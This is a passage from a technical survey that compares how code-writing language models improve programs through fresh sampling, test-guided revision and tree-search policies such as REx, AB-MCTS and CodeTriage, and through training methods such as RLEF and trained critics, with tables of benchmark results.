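The starting values are far too optimistic as probabilities, since most of GPT-4's revisions failed in Olausson and colleagues' data. But the search depends on how the programs rank and how quickly failures change that ranking.

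The formula also gives the chance that REx starts over. Right after the first program fails, the pool holds that program and the empty one. REx starts over if the empty program gets the higher draw, which has probability b(b + 1) / ((a + b)(a + b + 1)), where a and b are the failed program's two parameters.

| Share of tests the first program passes | Distribution with C = 20 | Mean | Chance that the next call is a fresh sample |
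|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Beta(1, 21) | 0.05 | 91% |
| 20% | Beta(5, 17) | 0.23 | 60% |
| 50% | Beta(11, 11) | 0.50 | 26% |
| 80% | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 | 6% |

REx behaves well in this first step, but two features cause trouble later. One appears on very hard tasks. If the first 20 calls were all fresh samples and every program failed every test, the empty program and the 20 failed ones would all have the distribution Beta(1, 21). The next call would then have a 1 in 21 chance of being a fresh sample, and would otherwise revise a program that passes no tests. Iscan's limited data on small models suggest that fresh samples do better in that situation. A larger C delays the problem.

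The other feature concerns anchoring. If a revision of a program that passes 80% of the tests only renames a few variables, the new program also passes 80%. REx counts one failure against the parent, which lowers its estimate, but adds the near-copy to the pool at the full starting value with no failures recorded. The 12 failures in the example above would be spread over a family of similar programs, none of which has failed often.

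### What REx gained

Tang and colleagues ran REx mainly with GPT-4, on three kinds of task. The programming problems came from the same part of APPS that Olausson and colleagues used. The visual puzzles were 40 problems from ARC, where the program must turn one colored grid into another, and each came with a person's description of the rule. The third task was to find 38 loop invariants, conditions that stay true every time a loop repeats. They are needed to prove that a program is correct, and a solver can check whether a proposed one is good enough. The budget was 64 calls for each ARC problem and 300 for each of the others.

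The paper counts the calls REx needed to match the best earlier result from a language model or, for the invariants, the best of the simple policies. REx needed about half as many calls on competition-level APPS problems, between a half and a fifth as many on the invariants, and fewer by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6 on ARC. It needed no fewer calls on introductory APPS problems.

By the end of the budget, REx had usually solved only slightly more problems than the best alternative. On the invariant problems it solved 73.7%, compared with 60.5% for a specialized solver whose features had been tuned for each problem. (A table in the paper's appendix lists 24 of 38 solved for that solver, which would be 63.2%.) Because the specialized solver doesn't use a language model, this comparison is better evidence for GPT-4 with a reliable checker than for the search policy.

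The better argument for REx is that it needs less tuning. Fixed width came close to REx on competition problems and ARC but was the worst policy on the invariants and the introductory problems. On the four harder benchmarks, REx with C = 20 ranked between first and fourth among all the settings tried. It ranked eleventh of twelve on the introductory problems, which are easy and leave little to explore, and greedy search came first there.

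Tang and colleagues expect progress on the hardest problems to come more from better models than from better search. They count a program as correct if it passes all the tests that guide the search, so their experiments don't show how well REx would work when those tests miss bugs.

### Adaptive branching tree search

REx keeps all its programs in one pool and does not track how they are related. Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, tracks these relationships in a tree. Starting from the root, it chooses a branch at each level, favoring branches that have scored well or have rarely been tried. It then adds new nodes at the bottom and uses their scores to update every ancestor. If a branch's descendants keep scoring badly, the search chooses that branch less often, even if the descendants are near-copies of each other.

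The standard version adds a fixed number of children to each node, once. That makes sense in a game with a limited number of legal moves, but a language model can always write another program from the same prompt. Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, removed the limit. In their method, AB-MCTS, every node has an extra option that stands for "write one more program from here". At the root this gives a fresh sample, and anywhere else it gives another revision of that node's program. One step works like this:

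1. Start at the root. For the "write one more" option and for the existing branches, draw a random score from a distribution that reflects the scores seen so far.
2. If "write one more" has the highest draw, call the model there. Otherwise move down to the chosen branch and repeat step 1.
3. Run the visible tests on the new program. Its score is the share it passes.
4. Add that score to the record of the option that produced it and of every node above it.

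AB-MCTS has two versions, which compute the distributions differently. AB-MCTS-A groups all existing branches into a single "continue" option and compares it with writing a fresh sample. If fresh samples have passed about 20% of the tests and revisions about 60%, it usually continues. AB-MCTS-M fits a separate statistical model at each node, with one group per branch and some shared parameters. A new branch has no scores yet, so the model predicts its scores from those of its siblings. AB-MCTS-M uses the data better but takes more computation.

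Both versions of AB-MCTS estimate the score of the next program, while REx estimates the chance that the next program is fully correct. AB-MCTS also learns how good fresh samples are on the task at hand, whereas REx only counts them.

Inoue and colleagues allowed 128 model calls per problem. The search used only visible tests or examples, and they then evaluated one program per problem (two for ARC) on the hidden ones. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

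| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 37.8% | 37.9% | 15.0% |
| Chain of revisions | 37.8% | 30.1% | 8.7% |
| Standard tree search, five children per node | 36.7% | 37.5% | 9.0% |
| AB-MCTS-M | 38.9% | 40.6% | 12.3% |
| AB-MCTS-A, best of two variants | 39.1% | 40.4% | 14.0% |

On the coding benchmarks, AB-MCTS beat fresh samples by one to three points. If the CodeContests run used the standard 165 test problems, a lead of 2.7 points is four or five problems. Results with DeepSeek-V3 were similar, except that standard tree search did best on LiveCodeBench, by 0.2 points. On ARC, fresh samples did best with both models. With the budget raised to 512 calls for DeepSeek-V3, fresh samples leveled off, while AB-MCTS kept improving and passed them.

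The long chain of revisions did worst on most of these tests, which fits the results for repair trees. Choosing adaptively gave a small gain. It also added waiting time that a count of calls doesn't include, although Thompson sampling allows several branches to grow in parallel.

A later test used a reasoning model, o4-mini. *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI*, from Sakana AI, which developed AB-MCTS, reports results on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC. With up to 250 calls per task, fresh samples covered 23% of the tasks and AB-MCTS covered 27.5%, a difference of about five tasks. The difference appeared after about 50 calls.

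The company then let the search choose the model (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1) as well as the branch, again by Thompson sampling. Coverage rose above 30%. On one task that no model solved alone, the other two models used a wrong program from o4-mini to reach a correct one. As in the previous section, the correct program still had to be selected from the candidates. A simple rule that picked two programs to submit, as the contest allows, scored 19.2%.

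### S*: a fixed tree with better selection

The S* system of Li and colleagues doesn't adapt the tree at all. It draws 16 fresh samples, revises each one up to twice using the visible tests, and puts its effort into choosing among the results. It selects in three steps:

1. The system groups the programs by their outputs on model-written inputs, as in the previous section.
2. For each pair of groups, the model sees one program from each and writes inputs on which the two should differ.
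3. The system runs both programs on those inputs and shows the model the real outputs. The model picks the better program, and the group with the most wins supplies the submission.

The model only has to choose which of two outputs fits the description, without predicting what a program will print. For example, programs C and E gave different outputs on [−3, 2], so the model chooses whether that input should give 0 or −3.

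On 511 LiveCodeBench problems, S* scored 61.3% with GPT-4o mini and 85.3% with o1-mini, 9.6 and 3.7 points more than the better of revision alone and fresh sampling alone. But S* had a much larger budget. It could generate 48 programs and make further calls for selection, while revision alone generated up to 3 programs and fresh sampling generated 16. The vote among the fresh samples also did not first remove programs that failed the visible tests, a step that had been the most valuable part of selection in other experiments.

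The results on CodeContests show how much a perfect choice would add.

| Model | One program | S* | Perfect choice among the S* programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 10.1% | 21.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.1% | 23.0% | 28.5% |
| o1-mini | 32.7% | 48.5% | 58.2% |

Li and colleagues also tested the parts separately on newer LiveCodeBench problems, with eight samples per problem. Two rounds of revision raised the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview from 72.6% to 74.2%, and gains for all the models leveled off after two or three rounds. The 72.6% is probably coverage. If so, revision raised coverage by 1.6 points with 16 extra programs per problem, while going from 8 to 32 fresh samples raised it to about 80%.

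In the selection test, submitting a random program that passed the visible tests solved 53.8% of problems on average over four models, and the full S* method solved 57.5%. Selecting with model-written tests that include expected outputs solved 55.3%, based on the paper's scores for the four models, which is about a point and a half better than random choice. The paper reports this average as 53.1% and concludes that such tests don't help, so it also overstates the S* method's lead over them.

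### Where the share of tests passed misleads

REx and AB-MCTS both rely on the share of tests passed, which measures how often a program is right but indicates very little about how hard it is to fix. In the worked example, program A passes two of the three visible tests, while B and D pass none, but a short edit would fix the single mistake in each of the three. A useless program that returns 0 for every list passes one test, because the third expected output is 0. With C = 20, REx would start A at 0.65, the useless program at 0.35, and B and D at 0.05.

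Crashes make the problem worse, because a program with the right algorithm and a misspelled variable fails every test and gets the lowest possible score. The models in Arimbur's experiments repaired name errors far more often than wrong answers, so the programs that are easiest to fix can be ranked last.

Programs that use the wrong algorithm but pass nearly every test rank at the top. DeepSeek-R1's ten slow programs in Zhang and Kothari's experiment are an example. REx would start nine of them at a mean of 0.95 and almost never draw a fresh sample, although the task needed a different algorithm.

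The score is also coarse when there are few tests. CodeContests problems have two visible tests on average, so most programs score 0, one half or 1. The search ends at a score of 1 whether or not the program is correct, so the score usually only separates failing programs that pass one test from those that pass none. ARC problems have the same weakness because each has only a few example grids.

### Reading the failure instead of counting tests

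Tang and colleagues suggested guiding the search with more information than pass rates. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) did this with CodeTriage, a small trained model with 0.6 billion parameters. When a program fails, the code-writing model first diagnoses the failure and describes up to three possible edits in words. For program A, these might be to add a check for odd numbers, start counting positions from one, or skip zeros. CodeTriage uses the test output, the diagnosis and each proposed edit to rank all the untried edits for all the programs so far. The system then generates code for only the top-ranked edit.

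The model predicts how many further revisions each edit needs before it leads to a fix. Let F(m) be the predicted chance of a fix within m revisions and b the number of levels left in the tree. The priority of an edit is the average of F(1) through F(b). Suppose three levels remain and one edit has a 30% chance of a fix on the first revision and no chance after that, so its F values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Another has no chance on the first revision, a 30% chance by the second and a 60% chance by the third, so its values are 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Both rank equally because both average 0.3. Ranking by the first value alone increased the search cost by 15%, and ranking by the last value alone increased it by 4%.

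To compare policies fairly, the researchers generated complete trees in advance, with three edits per program and four levels, and replayed every policy on the same trees. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the code for the 5,001 trees, which covered 982 contest problems, and each tree contained at least one fix. For each measure, the table shows the better AB-MCTS variant.

| Policy | Revisions until the first fix, on average | Output tokens until the first fix |
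|---|---|---|
| CodeTriage | 11.5 | 15,000 |
| AB-MCTS | 14.6 | 18,100 |
| REx | 14.9 | 17,000 |
| BG-MCTS | 15.7 | 20,000 |
| Random choice | 16.5 | 19,000 |
| Always the highest share of tests passed | 17.0 | 17,200 |
| Depth-first | 17.0 | 17,200 |
| Breadth-first | 17.1 | 22,400 |

Always revising the program with the highest pass rate was slightly worse than choosing at random. This method made the same choices as depth-first search on 99.7% of the trees, so it hardly ever returned to an earlier program because of its pass rate. REx and AB-MCTS, which also use pass rates but give some priority to programs that have seldom been revised, needed 10% and 12% fewer revisions than random choice, respectively. However, REx used only about 1% fewer tokens than depth-first search. Deep revisions probably use fewer tokens because a program at the last level needs no diagnosis or proposed edits.

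These savings are much smaller than the factor of two that Tang and colleagues reported, partly because each tree starts from one failed program and no policy could go back to the task description for a fresh sample. The experiment shows how to choose among revisions, but not whether a fresh sample would have been better than any of them. It also used the same tests to guide the search and to evaluate it.

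CodeTriage's lead comes from reading the text. On a separate set of trees, it needed 11.8 revisions with all its inputs, 14.4 without the proposed edits, 13.6 without the test output and diagnosis, and 17.1 with no text. The order in which the code-writing model listed its edits was also informative. A very small model given only that order and a few numbers, such as the pass rate and the depth, needed 14.5 revisions. A system without a trained ranker can use the order simply by trying the first-listed edit first.

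Training the ranker took a lot of compute because the trees for Qwen3-Coder-30B contain almost four million programs, each of which had to be generated and tested. When trained on 1% of the data, CodeTriage needed 14.7 revisions, about as many as AB-MCTS.

Sharony and colleagues then used the same ranker, without retraining, to guide eleven other code-writing models. With up to 16 revisions per starting program, CodeTriage solved 84.8% and REx 83.8%. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. Averaged over all budgets from 1 to 36 revisions, Devstral-Small-2 had a success rate of 67.7% with CodeTriage and 65.5% with the best other policy. GLM-5.2, the strongest of the eleven, scored 90.3% with both. A strong model fixes most programs with its first or second edit, which leaves little room for a search policy to improve the results.

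### Remaining budget and better tests

A fresh sample drawn early can still be revised several times, and one drawn with the last call can't. REx and AB-MCTS ignore this difference. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, built it into BG-MCTS, the fourth method in the table above. They multiply the bonus for neglected branches by ρ, the fraction of the token budget that remains, so it is half as large at the midpoint and a tenth as large when 90% of the budget is gone. The score for opening a new branch is

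average score of the existing branches + λ·ρ·(variance of their scores)

where λ is a constant. Early on, disagreement among the existing branches is a reason to add another. Near the end only the average counts.

Miyamoto and colleagues tested BG-MCTS on mathematics and physics, scoring answers with a trained model instead of tests. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B reached 43.4% with BG-MCTS, averaged over three budgets, compared with 39.0% for standard tree search and 42.7% for plain fresh samples. On Sharony and colleagues' code trees, BG-MCTS did worse than REx. Part of the method steers the search toward finishing incomplete answers, which has no effect on those trees because every node is already a complete program. BG-MCTS also needs a budget fixed in advance, while the experiments on those trees measured how much computation it took to reach a first fix. Starting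 with mostly fresh samples and finishing with mostly revisions may still suit code, but no experiment covered here shows that it does.

Other methods from 2026 try to give the search better information. *ReMCTS* (2026) stores a diagnosis of each failure in the tree, where other branches can use it. In REx and AB-MCTS, branches don't share diagnoses, so if the model discovers in one branch that the input can contain negative numbers, it has to discover this again in every other branch. Sharing diagnoses removes some of the independence that is the main strength of fresh samples, since one wrong diagnosis could mislead several branches.

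When the visible tests are few or missing, the search needs another score. *Understanding Scattered Forest Search* (2026) analyzes a method that has the model write its own validation tests and uses the results to decide whether to revise. A task counts as solved if any of up to k programs passes the hidden tests, so the reported score measures coverage but not selection. False alarms are harmful here, as in a revision loop, because a wrong expected output lowers a correct program's score and sends the search elsewhere.

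*AdverMCTS* (2026) runs two tree searches against each other. One searches for programs. The other searches for tests and earns its reward when a test makes the programs in a shared pool disagree. Programs that break under the new tests receive a penalty, so the test suite gets harder as the programs improve, and a program can't keep a high score by passing a few easy examples. Disagreement shows only that at least one program is wrong, so the system also needs a filter to decide which tests to trust. If most of the programs share a misreading of the task, that filter has the same difficulty as a vote among them. (Some systems run tree search only while training a model, to produce better examples for it; see "Training models to use test feedback".)

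## Training models to use test feedback

Most of the models in the earlier comparisons had little training in revising their own programs, and fresh samples often did better than their revisions. Training can change both sides of the break-even rule by making revisions more likely to succeed and fresh samples less varied.

### Practice at single answers

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes many answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from running tests. In single-turn training, each attempt ends after one answer, so the model never practices responding to a failure.

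In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model trained this way five attempts at each mathematics problem. In about 70% of the cases where all five failed, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. They also compared released models before and after single-turn RL. The share of new answers in a conversation fell from 57.6% to 51.7% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

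Their explanation is that RL concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, two independent draws match at least 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). But this argument assumes independent draws, so it applies to fresh samples too, and it predicts repetition in a conversation only if the model mostly ignores the feedback.

They then trained models over several turns, with only a message such as "try again" after each wrong answer. Five-turn training raised the share of problems that a 3-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts to 88.5%, from 79.7% with single-turn training. Two wrong programs are less likely to be identical than two wrong numbers, so the 70% figure may not carry over to code, where the same habit would look more like anchoring.

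### RLEF, turn by turn

RLEF, a method from Gehring and colleagues, trains models on whole conversations about code. They started from Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and used about 12,700 contest problems from CodeContests. Each training conversation follows the revision loop from the first section, in which the model writes at most three programs and gets feedback from the visible tests. When the conversation ends, the system runs the last program on the hidden tests as well. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and −1 if it fails any. Each response without valid code also lowers the reward by 0.2.

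The 0.2 penalty fixes a problem from early experiments, in which the model sometimes wrote invalid code in the turns before the last. The main reward depends only on the final program, so without the penalty, invalid code in an earlier turn would not directly lower the reward. Another reward term discourages the model from drifting far from its original behavior.

A second network estimates the expected reward at the start of each turn, and the update depends on how far the result differs from that estimate. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of solving the odd-numbers task within three programs. The expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it writes program A, sees the 54 and then writes E, the reward is 1. This is 1.4 more than expected, so both programs become more likely. If it writes C instead of E, C passes the visible tests and the conversation ends, but C fails on a negative odd number,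 so the reward is −1.

A training run took about 20 hours, on 288 GPUs for the 8B model and 2,304 for the 70B model.

### Three programs before and after training

Gehring and colleagues compared three independent samples with one conversation that produced up to three programs. In both cases, the system submitted one program per problem.

| Model | CodeContests: fresh | CodeContests: revision | HumanEval+: fresh | HumanEval+: revision | MBPP+: fresh | MBPP+: revision |
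|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 11.8% | 10.5% | 65.3% | 63.9% | 58.3% | 60.5% |
| 8B, after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% | 67.5% | 69.5% | 57.0% | 63.1% |
| 70B, untrained | 26.2% | 27.4% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 66.9% | 70.2% |
| 70B, after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% | 78.6% | 80.4% | 67.6% | 72.2% |

On CodeContests, the 70B model scored 1.2 points higher with revision than with fresh sampling before training, and 9.8 points higher, or about 16 problems, after training. The effect was weaker on the short-function benchmarks, which were not used in training. On HumanEval+, revision led by 1.8 points both before and after training, so training improved the 70B model's programs there without increasing the benefit of feedback.

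The 8B result is less certain because revision helped little on the 117 validation problems, which the researchers used to choose the final version of each model. The trained 8B model solved 16.2% of them with fresh samples and 17.2% with revision. For the 70B model, revision led by 11.7 points on those problems, similar to its lead on the test set.

All these runs used a temperature of 0.2, which makes three fresh samples less varied than they could be. At a temperature of 1.0 and with larger budgets, the trained models still did better with conversations than with fresh samples. For the same total number of programs, five-turn conversations gave the best results, although training had stopped at three turns. Ten turns gave no further benefit.

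### Does the trained model use the feedback?

A trained model might improve during a conversation simply because it tries something different each time. To test this, Gehring and colleagues ran a wrong solution to an unrelated problem on that problem's tests and gave the model the resulting message as feedback. The conversation still ended when the model's own program passed its visible tests.

When given the wrong messages, the trained models fixed far fewer of their errors. A single conversation was less likely to end in a correct program, and the drop grew as the model got more turns. However, the chance that at least one of ten conversations succeeded fell only slightly. So the trained model can still produce different programs without useful feedback, but it needs real test results to reach a correct one reliably.

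An irrelevant message could also mislead the model, so this test may overstate how much more real feedback helps than a neutral notice of failure. In another experiment, the 8B model was trained with a plain request to try again in place of test results. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% with feedback. That version always wrote three programs, so the gap also includes the benefit of stopping after a correct one.

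Training also reduced anchoring. The original models often repeated the same program after being shown its error, while the trained models made larger edits. The trained models' first programs gave fewer wrong answers but ran out of time more often.

Simpler kinds of training helped much less than RLEF. Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model to imitate 313,639 of its own successful conversations, but its score barely changed (27.2% against 27.5%). For the 8B model, they trained a separate repair model on pairs of failed and correct programs. Together with a model trained on single answers, it reached 12.6%, below the 16.0% from RLEF.

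Single-turn RL helped the 70B model revise, raising its score with revision from 27.5% to 32.9%. Liu, Wang and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, so single-turn training doesn't always make a model worse at revising. Training over several turns added another 7.2 points.

### Credit for a failed first program

In the RLEF example, program A became more likely because a later program succeeded. That makes sense if A's failure revealed something useful, but it also rewards the model for getting the first program wrong. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write low-level GPU programs, makes this objection to rewarding only the last or best turn. Its reward depends mainly on the first program and less on later turns, because every extra turn adds waiting time.

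Liu, Wang and colleagues used a simpler remedy. They halved the reward for each additional turn, which cut attempts by about 10% without lowering the success rate.

*MURPHY* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and rewards failed programs for the fixes that follow. It builds on GRPO, a form of RL that compares a group of answers to the same prompt instead of using a second network to estimate the expected reward. For each problem, the model writes eight programs, then eight revisions of each one that failed. As a simplified example with three revisions, suppose the first program passes 40% of the tests and its revisions pass 40%, 100% and 20%. One version of the method gives the first program the highest of these four scores, 1. The other averages the program's own score with the mean of its revisions' scores, which gives about 0.47.

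With up to three programs per task, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model solved 52.2% of HumanEval when trained on the best score, compared with 41.9% when trained on the average. Training on the best score also beat the strongest earlier training method in the comparison by up to 6.2 points. The feared drop in the quality of the first programs was small over two training turns. These results only compare revision loops with one another, so they don't show whether revision would beat drawing fresh samples from the same trained models.

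### Larger budgets and lost variety

With three programs per problem, RLEF raised the 70B model's score by 12.6 points, from 27.5% to 40.1%. With 100 programs and ten submissions per problem, the gain was 4.2 points, from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to less varied output after RL. That gain alone is weak evidence for their explanation, because with 100 programs the original model already solves many of the problems that training made easier.

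*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) lists which of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems a 7-billion-parameter model could solve before and after single-turn RL on code. After training, the model could solve one new problem but could no longer solve four others, so its total fell from 23 to 20.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), an RL-trained model solved 66.8% of problems within 256 samples, compared with 68.3% for its base model. A hybrid that adopted only some of the trained model's choices as it wrote solved 72.5%, and its first answers were nearly as good as the trained model's. The fully trained model may therefore not be the best choice for a system that can draw hundreds of samples.

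*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces the loss of diversity to the start of each answer. As RL raised a small model's success rate more than fiftyfold, a measure of how much of the solution space 320 samples reached fell from 0.337 to 0.111, and the earliest decisions narrowed the most. If the same happens with code, the model would settle on one algorithm too soon, and drawing more samples helps least with that kind of mistake.

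This narrowing is hard to prevent. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tried several RL methods on mathematics problems, including some designed to preserve diversity, and all of them reduced the number of distinct approaches the model used. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that variety also fell on questions the model had not yet solved, where variety is most useful. By contrast, the retraining by Fithian and colleagues increased coverage but made the first try slightly worse.

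Less is known about training over several turns, but it seems to make programs within a conversation more varied, as the larger edits after RLEF suggest. In the mathematics experiments by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the share of answers that didn't repeat an earlier one rose from 80% to over 90% during training, partly because the reward penalized repeats. But a system that runs many conversations also needs them to differ from one another, and RLEF's smaller gain at 100 programs suggests they may not differ enough.

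In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, telling it only when an answer was wrong. Multi-turn training didn't improve results over eight turns, and it lowered pass@8 on independent answers. However, they evaluated at temperature zero, where eight independent answers should be nearly identical, so the lower score shows that single answers got worse but is little evidence of how training affected their variety.

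### Tree search during training only

A model trained only on the conversations it would naturally produce may get few examples of unusual fixes. *TGPR* (Ozerova and Trofimova, 2025) uses a search tree to produce more varied training examples. It picks the next program to revise by Thompson sampling, as REx does, and scores each program by adding the share of tests it passes to its similarity to a reference solution. This sum can reach 2, but the sampling formula needs a score of at most 1, so the system presumably rescales it. GRPO then trains the model on the programs from the tree. The finished model works without the tree, so the search adds no computation after training.

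*From Search to Policy*, the ICML 2026 version, reports gains of up to 4.4 points in pass@1 and 5.2 in pass@10 over ordinary GRPO. The 2025 paper reported a 12.5-point pass@10 gain on APPS, but its models were far weaker. The ICML model solved 77.6% of MBPP and 41.2% of LiveCodeBench with a single greedy program, so at least some of what it learned from repairs improved its first attempts. The pass@10 gains are an encouraging sign for the variety of its programs, but ten samples are too few to show the losses that appear at 256 samples.

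### Training a critic

Another option is to leave the code-writing model alone and train a second model to explain its mistakes. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, called their method CTRL and trained the critic in two stages:

1. A model writes critiques with the test results in view. For a program that fails every test, the instructions tell it to recommend starting over. The critic then learns to produce these critiques without seeing the results.
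2. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and the code-writing model revises the program once for each. A critique earns a reward if its revision passes all the tests, and GRPO updates the critic.

The system needs no tests after training. On CodeContests, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9% of the problems with one program. One revision based on the raw test output raised this to 9.0%, and one based on the trained critic's comments raised it to 11.8%. The untrained model's critiques also gave 11.8%, but it wrote them from test results. Five rounds with the critic raised the score to 16.2%. The critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds.

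Revisions guided by the critic were less similar to the original program than revisions guided by the model's own critiques were (0.31 against 0.48), so the training seems to have weakened anchoring. They also timed out more often on LiveCodeBench, where the gains were only about three points. All these gains are measured against a single program, so they include the benefit of retrying.

Training one model to both write and judge programs can work too. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixed practice at judging programs into ordinary RL and scored 2.4 points higher on LiveCodeBench than RL alone. Training only on judging programs did worse than ordinary RL.

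### Advice before the first attempt

Test feedback often reveals a requirement that the model overlooked, and a system could point out that requirement before the model writes anything. In *TIPCODER*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this. They had Gemini 3 Pro solve programming tasks with test feedback and kept the cases where its first program failed and a later one passed. Gemini then reviewed each conversation with the code hidden and wrote a tip about what the first attempt had missed. The researchers kept a tip only if it led a weaker model to a correct program, which left 2,126 examples.

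RL then improved the tip-writing model, with a reward based on how many more tests a program passed with the tip than without it. A useless tip therefore gets no reward, even on an easy task. In use, the system generates one program with the tip and one without, and a learned ranker picks between them without running any tests.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The same ranker chose among the fresh samples, and the token counts include its input.

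| Method | HumanEval+ | Tokens | BigCodeBench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fresh samples | 85.8% | 1,322 | 36.3% | 1,619 |
| Eight fresh samples | 84.2% | 4,610 | 44.6% | 5,828 |
| One program with a tip, one without | 88.2% | 2,812 | 43.9% | 2,546 |

Tips did better than eight fresh samples on HumanEval+ and nearly as well on BigCodeBench, using about half the tokens. But the ranker limits fresh sampling's scores. On HumanEval+, the score fell when the number of samples rose from two to eight, which shouldn't happen with a good selector. Filtering by visible tests was the most useful step in earlier selection experiments and would probably narrow the gap.

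The same experiments compared CTRL's critic with a second fresh sample, using the same ranker. Averaged over HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the critic's results ranged from 0.5 points worse to 1.5 points better across four code-writing models, so a trained critic isn't clearly better than another try on short functions.

Some of TIPCODER's gain also comes from having any advice at all. Using tips from an untrained model lowered the average score over three benchmarks by only 0.9 to 1.8 points. Across 6,504 cases, choosing the program with a tip fixed 310 failures and broke 117 correct programs. One harmful tip was to ignore letter case, which the task did not ask for.

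## Optimisation tasks, where every attempt gets a score

Most of the tasks so far have a right answer. Programmers also ask models to make existing programs faster or smaller, and on those tasks every working program gets a score, such as its running time.

Scores make it much easier to choose among candidates, because the system can measure each program and keep the best one that still gives correct results. They also make near misses more useful. A correct program that runs 5% slower than the record is usually a good starting point for the next edit, though it may not help if a faster version needs a different algorithm.

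pass@k doesn't fit such tasks, so researchers report the expected best score of N attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give an example with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. There are ten ways to choose two of the five. The 9 is the better score in four of those pairs, the 7 in three, the 5 in two and the 4 in one, so the expected best of two runs is (4×9 + 3×7 + 2×5 + 4)/10 = 7.1. With L runs sorted from worst to best, the i-th run is the best in C(i−1, N−1) of the C(L, N) possible groups. If every score is 0 or 1, this gives the pass@k formula from the first section.

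### Writing faster GPU kernels

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's operations on a graphics processor. In each task, the model receives code written with PyTorch, a standard neural network library, and is asked for a faster replacement. Level 1 has 100 tasks with a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 tasks with several operations in a row, which a good kernel can merge into one. Level 3 has 50 complete networks.

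A kernel succeeds if it matches PyTorch's output on five random inputs and runs faster than PyTorch. This criterion reduces running time to pass or fail, but the system can still time every kernel and keep the fastest correct one.

The researchers gave each method ten model calls per task. Fresh sampling used a high temperature. Revision had three versions. In the first, the model saw only its earlier code. The second added the execution results (compiler errors, correctness checks and running time), and the third also added a timing profile, which breaks the running time down by operation. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one successful kernel.

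| Level and model | One attempt | Ten fresh samples | Revision: earlier code | Revision: code and execution results | Revision: code, results and timing profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| 1, DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 11% | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| 1, DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | not run | 18% | 41% | 43% |
| 2, Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 3% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| 2, DeepSeek-V3 | 4% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
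| 2, DeepSeek-R1 | 36% | not run | 44% | 62% | 72% |
| 3, Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| 3, DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 14% | 14% | 22% | 14% |
| 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | not run | 4% | 12% | 18% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that revision beat fresh sampling in five of the six cases where they ran both. However, they count a case as a win if any of the three kinds of feedback did better, and a user has to choose the feedback in advance. With execution results, revision won four cases, tied one and lost one, and adding the timing profile gave the same count. With only the earlier code, it won one, tied one and lost four. This fits the earlier evidence that showing a model its own failed program does harm unless test results come with it.

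The benefit of feedback depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, improved with every added kind of information at every level. On Level 2 it went from 44% with earlier code to 72% with all the information. Both runs had ten calls, so the 28-point gain measures the benefit of the added information for this model. For the two other models, adding the timing profile helped in three cases and hurt in three. R1 has no fresh-sampling result because its API had no temperature setting, so its rise from 36% to 72% on Level 2 includes an unknown benefit from trying again.

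Execution failures, such as compiler errors and crashes, were the most common problem at first, and revision fixed many of them. Within ten turns, R1 wrote a correct kernel, though not always a fast one, for more than 90% of the Level 1 and Level 2 tasks. Nearly all the remaining incorrect kernels ran but gave wrong output. With 100 fresh samples, DeepSeek-V3 reached 37% on Level 2 but never wrote a correct kernel for any of 34 variants of convolution (an operation common in image models) on Level 1.

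### A compiler task that favored sampling

*Compiler Generated Feedback for Large Language Models* (Grubisic, Cummins and colleagues, 2024), an older study of code size, found the opposite. It used a 7-billion-parameter model trained to choose the compiler optimization passes that give the fewest instructions. The compiler does the rewriting, and each pass preserves what the program computes, so the result is always correct and the system only has to count instructions.

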